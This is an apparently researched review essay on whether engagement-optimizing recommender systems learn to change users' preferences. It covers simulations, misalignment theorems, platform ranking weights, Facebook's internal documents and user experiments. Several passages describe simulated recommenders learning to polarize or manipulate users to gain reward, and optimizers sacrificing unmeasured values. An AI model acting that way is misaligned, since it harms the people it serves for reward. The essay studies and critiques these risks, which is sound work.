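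A company that runs A/B tests and keeps the winners also has an outer loop. For the user who sees 30 posts a day and changes after 300 extreme ones, a version of the feed that showed extreme posts would be 30 clicks behind after ten days but six ahead, out of about 210, after fourteen. A two-week test would favor that version, but someone would have to propose it and keep the test running while it got fewer clicks for the first ten days.

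Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing people a topic always makes them more interested in it, and people who like what they see come back more often. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. But the outer loop increased the change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Among less accurate ones, it was associated with slightly less change than ordinary training. This gives the scaling claim a little support, though the simulation is very simple.

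Their proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it did there. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation. A platform could try something similar by reassigning users to different versions of the feed every day. But the platform would then also miss slow benefits, such as the watch time that YouTube eventually gained by demoting trashy videos.

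### A simulated system that polarizes people

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, modeled something closer to Russell's case, a reinforcement learning system that recommends political posts. They say that user tampering is learnable if the system could gain reward by changing users' opinions. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The definition is precise, but nobody can apply it directly to a real platform, because that would require retraining the system on people whom recommendations don't affect.

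In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations in a row to one of five users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a left- or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking posts from their own side goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarized.

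The system learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it worked out which way the user leaned. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. The system gave up clicks early to get more later, as the arithmetic predicts. The centrist user, whose preferences the simulation kept fixed, got centrist posts.

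A much cruder strategy performed about as well. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best. The random phase would also have polarized users a little. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though safer ones were nearly as good. But the small difference also suggests that tampering gained the system very little. They deliberately chose a learning method that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually, and gave it only three possible actions. A commercial system choosing among millions of posts has no such guarantee, and might never detect so small an advantage.

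### Predicting a change before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. A company would train a model on logs of what people saw and chose to infer how their preferences developed. It would then run the new recommender on people simulated with that model and check where their preferences end up.

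The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and in some parts of the circle they choose less randomly, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving them there. The researchers then scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: those they had when they chose (the engagement score), those they started with, and those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random, which the researchers call "natural".

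| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic system, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their starting tastes. The myopic system moved people in the same direction, though less far. Carroll and colleagues then retrained both systems with a penalty for moving users away from their starting and natural tastes. This brought the tastes of the reinforcement learning system's users much closer to what they would otherwise have been, but reduced its engagement by 30%. The paper describes this as "slightly lower engagement", but a company would probably consider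 the loss large, especially since the myopic system without the penalty gets more engagement.

The ranking of the reinforcement learning systems stayed the same when the researchers used only the preferences the model had inferred from the logs, not the true ones. This is the most useful result for a real platform, which never observes preferences directly. The result still depends on assumptions about how people choose, and real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

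### Are the simulated users too easy to change?

In all of these simulations, the researchers assumed that recommendations change people, which is the point in dispute. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift takes place in their news simulation "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they warn that not every real setting will be like that.

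The three simulations also make incompatible assumptions about how people change. In one, people grow to like whatever they see. In another, seeing the other side's posts drives them further toward their own. In the third, they adopt whichever tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Showing right-wing posts to left-wing people polarizes them under the second rule, but would make them more interested in right-wing posts under the first. A recommender learns to exploit whichever weakness the programmer gave the simulated people, so the simulations can't show which weakness real people have.

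The simulated users also change quickly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system uses about a quarter of a 30-post session, or seven or eight posts, to polarize a user. Carroll and colleagues' training data follow each user for only ten choices. If real people need hundreds of posts to change, it is much harder for a recommender to learn to act on the same incentive.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a way to separate the effect of the incentive from that of the users' design. The method trains a system to ignore any reward it gets by changing a protected part of the world. In the paper's example, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly only by pushing someone off a path into a river. Normal training teaches it to push. With the new objective, it takes the long way round, but it will use the short path if the person falls in by accident.

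They then reran the toy news simulation, scoring recommenders as if users' interests had stayed the same or had developed under random recommendations. This slowed the change in interests, with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even a random recommender changed interests somewhat. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so an accurate recommender, which keeps showing them the same topic, will change their interests whether or not it is rewarded for doing so. Much of the change in such a simulation is therefore not evidence of manipulation.

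Farquhar and colleagues suggest that real political preferences may be more stable than simulated ones, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. Researchers need experiments with people to find out. The simulations show that if recommendations can change people quickly and in ways that increase the system's reward, a recommender trained with standard methods can learn to change them without anyone intending it. Consistent with this, the system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation left alone the centrist, the one user it couldn't change.

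Some newer models give users more control. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) lets people's opinions drift back toward the ones they started with. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people cut back on the platform to limit how much their opinions drift. Cutting back can eliminate the recommender's incentive to change users. In the example with moderate and extreme items, a changed user who views at least 37.5% fewer items clicks no more in total than before, so the recommender never gains from the change, however long the horizon.

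But people may not manage to cut back. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users who decide rationally whether to start watching but impulsively how long to stay. It examines how far ahead they have to think to teach the algorithm what is good for them. In this model it is the user who has to plan far ahead, which demands a lot of someone choosing a video.

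### A theorem that doesn't need changeable users

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a pessimistic conclusion without assuming that anyone's tastes change. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the optimizer's target includes only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's target includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a value of 16. As the system moves resources toward its target, the value at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes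 are at 5, so people who judged the system by its early results would be very pleased with it. After that the value falls. If no attribute can go below zero, it ends at about 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left.

The theorem gives two conditions under which the final state can be arbitrarily bad. First, for every level of value $u$, the set of achievable states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, fully optimizing any fixed target that leaves something out ends with a value no higher than $u$. If the first condition fails, an optimizer can maximize at least one incomplete target without this guarantee of a bad outcome. The floor at zero limits the damage in the numerical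 example.

Russell was probably referring to this theorem, which came from his own center, when he called the harm a mathematical result. But the theorem supports only the proxy claim, not the predictability claim, because it doesn't involve a system that learns to change its users. Its assumptions also fit a feed imperfectly, since a platform often revises its target and never optimizes it completely. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), a simpler simulation, found that recommenders that maximize engagement were generally, but not always, worse for its toy society than aligned ones.

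Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The optimizer can keep the omitted attributes constant, or people can keep updating the target to include whatever matters most at the time, as long as the system doesn't change things too much between updates. Platforms do a rough version of this updating when they make hundreds of adjustments to their rankings. Updating works only if the people doing it can tell what is getting worse and want to stop it. In the feed example, community well-being is both the hardest attribute to measure and one that the system sacrifices.

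Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem about much more capable systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They note that it was unclear whether earlier scenarios, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. The theorem covers fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer does much worse than random behavior, and preventing this would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also show that limiting the system's capability by the right amount makes it both safe and useful.

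This fits the scaling claim well, since the same target can be helpful in a weak system and disastrous in a strong one. It doesn't show that a feed's recommender is close to that strong. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with systems that have a vast range of possible strategies, while a recommender mostly chooses the order of posts that other people wrote.

### Which changes are wrong

Even a company that could measure how its feed changes people would have to decide which changes to prevent. A news service, for example, would be useless if it never changed anyone's beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four things that might distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

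None of the four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) is easy to apply. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, because a system can manipulate people by accident, or have an incentive to manipulate them and never learn how. The researchers treat intent as something like planning, which one might detect by checking whether the system adapts when people respond differently to its influence, but outsiders can seldom run this test. Covertness means that people don't know how the system is trying to change them, and almost any feed might qualify, because few users understand how feeds work. Judging harm requires knowing how people would otherwise have turned out.

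That comparison is the hardest part. If the baseline is people's starting preferences, everything they learn counts as damage. Carroll and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations instead, but a random feed also influences people, and it's hard to see why its effects should count as natural. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some people welcome the changes a feed causes. Telling these from unwelcome changes requires knowing people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to acquire a taste for opera but not for gambling, even if the two changes look equally large in the logs.

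Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a man called Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories but would always want them if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The first such video scores −100 and each later one +100, so a system with a horizon of three steps or more converts him. Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe someone who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the others, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine whether the earlier or later self's judgment should count.

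The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each:

| Objective | How it judges the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's tastes at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By their tastes at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | By their tastes at the start | Can lock people into old tastes |
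| Natural shifts | By the tastes they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current tastes, which must develop as they would without the system | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the next response alone | Still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of tastes that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
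| ParetoUD | By all the tastes the person could have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often allows only doing nothing |

A reinforcement learning recommender that maximizes total clicks is closest to the first, which is why Russell's worry applies to it. Using only a person's initial tastes can still lead a system to change them, though this seems safer. The paper's example is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life. ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight, and it permits nothing for Bob because the two versions of him disagree about every conspiracy video.

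Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct definition exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help each other acceptably without one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a more practical approach and limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from where a baseline system would have taken them. It limits both each step and the total over time, since 300 small nudges could each stay within the limit for a single step and still add up to a large change. In this proposal, the appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so two regulators could choose different baselines and disagree about whether the same feed had broken the same limits.

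## What code, engineering papers and internal documents show

Russell's argument depends on the system maximizing clicks and planning ahead. By 2019, when he published it, YouTube and Facebook had stopped ranking by clicks alone, and the ranking models they had described publicly mostly predicted immediate responses. But both companies were using reinforcement learning in parts of their products.

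### Targets that kept changing

YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. But people can watch something for an hour and wish they hadn't, so YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would give.

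Raw watch time still mattered at YouTube, where managers set a goal in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day. The site reached it in 2016, according to John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018). *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube model that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers tuned the weights on these predictions by hand. "Click-maximizing" is therefore a poor description of YouTube in 2019. But the company had revised its target twice because people were watching things they didn't value, and those revisions support the proxy claim for clicks and, to a lesser extent, for watch time.

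Facebook made its best-known change in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", mostly between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021 show how the company scored these interactions. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other, so an angry argument between relatives could score highly.

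*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) describes how Facebook changed the weights of its emoji reactions. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It cut the angry face to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, and that September it set the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and they were as active as before. This supports the amplification claim, but it also suggests that some of the anger came from a weight that staff had chosen and could change without losing engagement.

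Staff at other platforms have had similar experiences, according to the 2024 workshop report by Cunningham and colleagues. They found that adding other signals to predicted engagement can bring people back more often than using predicted engagement alone. These signals include quality scores, survey questions about individual posts, and approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Few users use controls such as "show me less of this", but the choices they make with them agree well with quality scores and survey answers. People who build such signals are probably more likely to attend a workshop about them, so the report may somewhat overstate how well the signals work.

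### Scoring two posts with Twitter's weights

Twitter's engineers were also satisfied with engagement-based ranking. In an article on the TensorFlow blog (2019), they wrote that both their metrics and their user surveys showed people were happier when the timeline put the "best" posts first. Outsiders learned what "best" meant on March 31, 2023, when Twitter released much of its ranking code. Twitter also published its weights, which no major platform had done before, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

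*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. Social Media Today also lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Suppose the system is choosing between a photo of an eclipse and a complaint about tipping in restaurants. The example below uses Twitter's weights with invented probabilities.

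| Predicted action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Complaint: chance | Complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.0675 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Reply the author engages with | 75 | 0.05% | 0.0375 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Total | | | 0.225 | | 0.450 |

The photo is five times as likely to get a like and twice as likely to get a retweet, but the complaint scores twice as high. The formula didn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones, so someone who was annoyed by a post and argued with its author raised its score. The formula also had a weight of −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of an author. If the complaint were 0.31 percentage points more likely than the photo to get such feedback, the photo would score higher. The system could therefore penalize posts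 that people disliked, but only if they gave that feedback.

X kept the weighted sum in the version it released in January 2026, but did not publish the new weights until August. Li and Gao report that by then X had cut the weight of a reply to 5, while a like was still worth 0.5 and a repost (formerly a retweet) 1. Counting only those three actions, the photo would now win by 0.145 to 0.13, whereas under the 2023 weights it would have lost by 0.19 to 0.30. In Social Media Today's summary of the August list, the largest positive weight is 20, for copying a link to the post, while a report counts −234, a mute −59 and a block −31.

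Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the site's reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies led to more of the same. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that X had since boosted the reply prediction fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. His diagnosis is good evidence for the amplification claim, since he had access to the data and little reason to exaggerate the problem. The improvement needs outside confirmation, because he had a strong incentive to report one.

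Lowering the reply weight may reduce anger without reducing misinformation. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to low-credibility sites got 33% of their engagement from replies, compared with 46% for those linking to high-credibility sites, so a high reply weight puts low-credibility posts at a disadvantage. Adjusting the weights did little to close the exposure gap between the two groups, and sometimes widened it.

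Requiring a minimum level of predicted replies and quotes worked better in the simulation. Posts below the threshold no longer got full credit for their predicted likes and retweets, which shifted exposure away from low-credibility sites without reducing engagement. But Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of careful thought, which is hard to reconcile with Bier's account, and the threshold could reward fights as well as discussion.

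### What the published code leaves out

Narayanan pointed out that the most informative part of Twitter's 2023 release was the weights, which Twitter kept in a file separate from the code because it changed them so often. Twitter couldn't release the trained models without exposing users' data, so nobody outside the company could run the system and see which posts it favored. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on how many people saw those posts depended on which posts they were competing with, so it wasn't necessarily a two- to fourfold increase.

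The code showed some of what Twitter's managers cared about. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) describes metrics about Elon Musk's own experience of the site, and others covering prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter fed these metrics into its A/B testing platform, which it had used in the past to decide what to launch. Twitter could therefore have kept a change because it benefited Musk's account, even though no model had learned to favor him. Twitter soon deleted the code that collected statistics on these groups.

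Later versions are harder to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the company's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source. In 13 places they could trace no further because the decision depended on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. For example, the code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it, but the live system can override that number. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection, and they became harder to inspect once X's language model, Grok, had a role in both.

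This matters for Russell's argument because a harmful strategy would be in the trained model, not in a line of code. A January 2026 comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes a similar point about politics, that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the algorithm if the model has learned that anger keeps people on the site. That is plausible, but no one can confirm or refute it from the released code. The published weights do show that X scores each post by what it predicts the user will do with it. None of them rewards making the user easier to predict later.

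### Where systems planned ahead

The YouTube system described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) came closest to Russell's description. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if high reward followed it. The system chose from millions of videos and passed its candidates to a separate ranker. It credited each recommendation with what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours. That window could cover a long evening's viewing, but it was too short to capture a gradual change in someone's politics.

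In a live test, refining the method to account for users seeing several recommendations at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. Both versions in the test used reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't measure what YouTube gained by looking ahead. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) that Minmin Chen, who led the work, had described the system in a talk as YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with views up by nearly 1%. "We can really lead the users toward a different state", she said, contrasting this with recommending familiar content.

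That remark is the closest any engineer on record has come to describing Russell's mechanism. But in reinforcement learning, a "state" is whatever the system's model records about its situation, so a user who has just discovered a new hobby is in a different state. Leading users to a new state could be manipulation or a good recommendation. It also doesn't necessarily make them more predictable, since someone with a new interest may be harder to predict for a while.

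YouTube also tested *SlateQ* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which chooses a whole set of videos to show together. The number of possible sets is astronomical, so SlateQ estimates the long-term value of each video separately and combines the estimates:

$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\,\bar{Q}(s, i)$$

Here $s$ is the user's current state, $A$ is the set of videos, $P(i \mid s, A)$ is the chance that the user picks video $i$ from the set, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the engagement expected from then on if they pick it. Future engagement is counted without a fixed cutoff, but later engagement counts for less. In live tests, the system increased engagement significantly over a myopic one. This is better evidence that planning ahead increases engagement than the REINFORCE result is. The sum relies on the assumption that only the video a person picks affects what they do next, so SlateQ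 can't learn to change people with headlines that they see but don't click.

Facebook used reinforcement learning for the notifications that call people back to the app, an example raised in the replies to Groff in 2021. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the software, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls the paper the clearest public account of how a company builds such a system. Facebook's previous system scored each notification with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much like Twitter's formula, and missed benefits that appeared much later. The new system estimates the total future reward from sending a notification, $Q(\text{send})$, and from not sending it, $Q(\text{drop})$. It sends the notification when $Q(\text{send})$ exceeds $Q(\text{drop})$ by a large enough margin.

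The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. The system therefore gained little by notifying someone who would have opened the app anyway. In an A/B test, it started level with the old system, then overtook it as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, but give no percentage. A second version, for people who manage Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data to find those whom notifications would keep active in the long run. It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without reducing the quality of the notifications.

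Horizon also has a tool that checks whether a problem is suitable for reinforcement learning. One of its checks is whether the system's actions change some feature of the situation that also predicts reward. Simulated recommenders learned to change their users under a similar condition. But the feature could be as ordinary as the number of notifications someone got yesterday, and the paper doesn't examine whether anyone's tastes changed.

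These systems look ahead, so Russell was right that companies had deployed learners with an incentive to influence later behavior. But their limits make the rest of his argument less likely to hold. The notification system can plan over weeks, but its only choice is whether to send a message. Kuaishou's later system looks ahead across sessions but controls only eight weights. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender chose from millions of videos but looked only hours ahead. SlateQ is a partial exception, with many possible actions and no fixed limit on how far ahead it looks. The reported gains are all in engagement or retention, which would rise whether a system had found better videos or made people easier to please.

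### The Facebook disclosures

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave regulators, Congress and The Wall Street Journal thousands of pages copied from the company's internal network. They included several studies of the 2018 change. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that the change had pushed them toward attacking their opponents. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Data scientists also warned that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

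Staff proposed giving predicted reshares less weight, and Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. According to an internal note about a 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook's target sounded better than clicks, but even with evidence that it was going wrong, the chief executive still used it to decide whether to fix the problem. This could happen without an algorithm that understands or plans anything.

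Other documents concern how the feed or the app affected users. For *Carol's Journey to QAnon* (2019), a Facebook researcher set up an account for an invented conservative mother in North Carolina. Within two days, the site was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. The company replied that the study covered one hypothetical user and had helped inform the decision to ban QAnon. Both points are fair, and the test shows only that the site made these recommendations, not how many real people followed them.

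However, in an internal experiment in February 2018, Facebook turned off ranking for 0.05% of its users, as Alex Kantrowitz reported in his newsletter Big Technology in 2021. Those users hid 50% more posts and had 20% fewer meaningful interactions. The fall in interactions is unsurprising, because ranking was supposed to increase them. But hiding a post is a deliberate rejection, so the rise in hidden posts is evidence against the proxy claim, at least when the alternative is no ranking at all.

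The surveys about Instagram got the most attention. Among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32% said that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that most girls with this problem said the app helped or made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Facebook also said that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers, and Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations". Both sides' figures record what girls believed about the cause of their feelings, with no comparison group, so they don't measure Instagram's effect. They also don't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the photos the girls' friends posted.

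Haugen chose which documents to copy, and reporters chose which of those to write about. The resulting collection is good evidence for facts that a single document can establish, such as that an angry face once counted as five likes or that a manager received a warning, but poor evidence for how often something happened. If Facebook ran 1,000 studies and 50 found serious harm, those 50 could fill a newspaper series whether the other 950 were reassuring or did not measure harm. Published engineering papers have the opposite bias, because companies rarely write about launches that harmed users.

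### In court

American law makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post. Families, school districts and more than 40 states have therefore sued over design features, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says their products got her addicted as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

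The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). That finding concerns the company's conduct and one person's injuries. It doesn't separate the recommender from the rest of the product or establish whether an algorithm learned to change anyone's preferences. Hooking people on purpose also differs from the problem in *Human Compatible*, where a machine causes harm by pursuing a target that its makers thought was harmless.

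Lawsuits also bring out documents that were never leaked, though lawyers on each side quote the pages that help their clients. In November 2025, filings in a federal case by school districts and others revealed Project Mercury, a study that Meta began with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence of harm, while Meta says the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. Even if the plaintiffs are right, the results can't be attributed to the ranking alone, because participants also gave up their friends' messages, their groups and the advertisements.

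## Tests of whether recommendations change what people want

Under Groff's 2021 distinction, a recommender can introduce someone to climbing videos without changing what they want, even if they then watch twenty more. Few studies come close to testing whether recommendations change preferences in his sense. Most measure something related, such as the ratings people give or how varied their choices are.

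### Ratings in the laboratory

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three laboratory experiments that provide the clearest evidence that a recommender can alter people's judgments. The experiments tested for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. The researchers gave some of them a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender, that they would rate it 4.5 stars, and gave others a made-up prediction of 1.5. Among people who saw the prediction before watching, those shown the high number gave the episode 3.48 stars on average and those shown the low number gave it 2.78, a difference of 0.71 SD. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22 on average.

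The effect was about as large when people saw the number after the episode had finished, so the number probably influenced the rating they gave rather than how much they enjoyed watching. Trust in the source also mattered. When the researchers described the recommender as an early version making a tentative guess, the difference shrank to 0.25 stars, which could easily have been due to chance.

The next experiment used a real recommender to predict how each of 197 people would rate a show they hadn't seen. The researchers showed some predictions unchanged and raised or lowered others by 1.5 stars. People who saw a raised prediction rated their show about half a star higher, relative to the true prediction, than people who saw a lowered one. Showing an unchanged prediction made no difference compared with showing none. When 61 other people rated jokes, their ratings moved an average of 0.35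 stars for each star the researchers had shifted the prediction.

A recommender that displays its predictions can therefore make them come true. Suppose it predicts four stars for a movie that someone would otherwise have given three. If that person moves 0.35 stars toward the prediction, the error falls from 1 star to 0.65, and the recommender looks 35% more accurate even though its prediction hasn't changed. It then trains on the distorted rating. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls attempts to remove this distortion afterwards "very problematic", probably because the effect varies between people and items. In later experiments, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

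These experiments tested a different mechanism from the one in *Human Compatible*. They recorded the ratings people gave right after a show or joke, not what they chose to watch a week later, and a feed like TikTok's doesn't display predicted ratings. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the ratings as preferences that people construct when asked. If so, people may not have had a settled opinion of the sitcom for the displayed rating to change. Adomavicius and colleagues left open how far a recommender could sway people by repeatedly showing them biased ratings, which is closer to what Russell was worried about.

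### What people expect to enjoy

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested how recommendations influence choices through a field experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site run by University of Minnesota researchers that recommends movies but doesn't stream them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen movies with the highest predicted ratings and split them at random into three sets of equal predicted quality. The site recommended movies from only one set. It asked users about movies from a second set without recommending them, which at least brought those movies to mind, and it left the third set alone.

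The experiment ran from March to October 2021. The researchers compared movies that the site had recommended or asked users about with others of the same predicted quality. Users watched 3.2% of the recommended movies, 1.4% of those the site only asked about, and 1.2% of the others. Reminding people that a movie existed therefore accounted for little of the recommendations' effect.

*The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021), the plan for the experiment, predicted that a recommendation would make people more certain about a movie and bring their expected rating closer to the site's. On average, it did neither. The estimates imply a small effect for people who were most unsure to begin with, whose expected ratings moved about 0.05 stars closer to the site's. The test probably understates the effect because it leaves out people who had watched the movie by the next survey, and they may have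 been the ones the recommendation convinced. Recommendations also raised the probability that people would open a movie's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%.

So the recommendations seem to have worked largely by giving people information or prompting them to look for it. The experiment didn't test whether six months of them changed anyone's taste. But it did find that watching a movie made people more certain about similar movies, and people were more likely to watch movies they felt certain about. Someone who follows a recommendation for a heist movie may then watch more heist movies because they know what to expect. Their choices become narrower and easier to predict, even though, by Groff's definition, their taste hasn't changed. This makes it hard to interpret any study that looks only at what people watched. (*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, released in 2024, lets other researchers study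 what users expected before they chose.)

### Twenty years of Amazon reviews

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) tested a theory close to Russell's. The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff had argued that companies that profit from predicting people's behavior will eventually try to shape it, because shaping behavior is the surest way to predict it. Rystrøm reasoned that if Amazon had done this, its customers should have found it increasingly hard to change their preferences. He looked for this trend in book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019.

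The measure starts with a score for each user's interest in a category, such as thrillers, during a period $t$:

$$c_t = \sum_j m_j r_j$$

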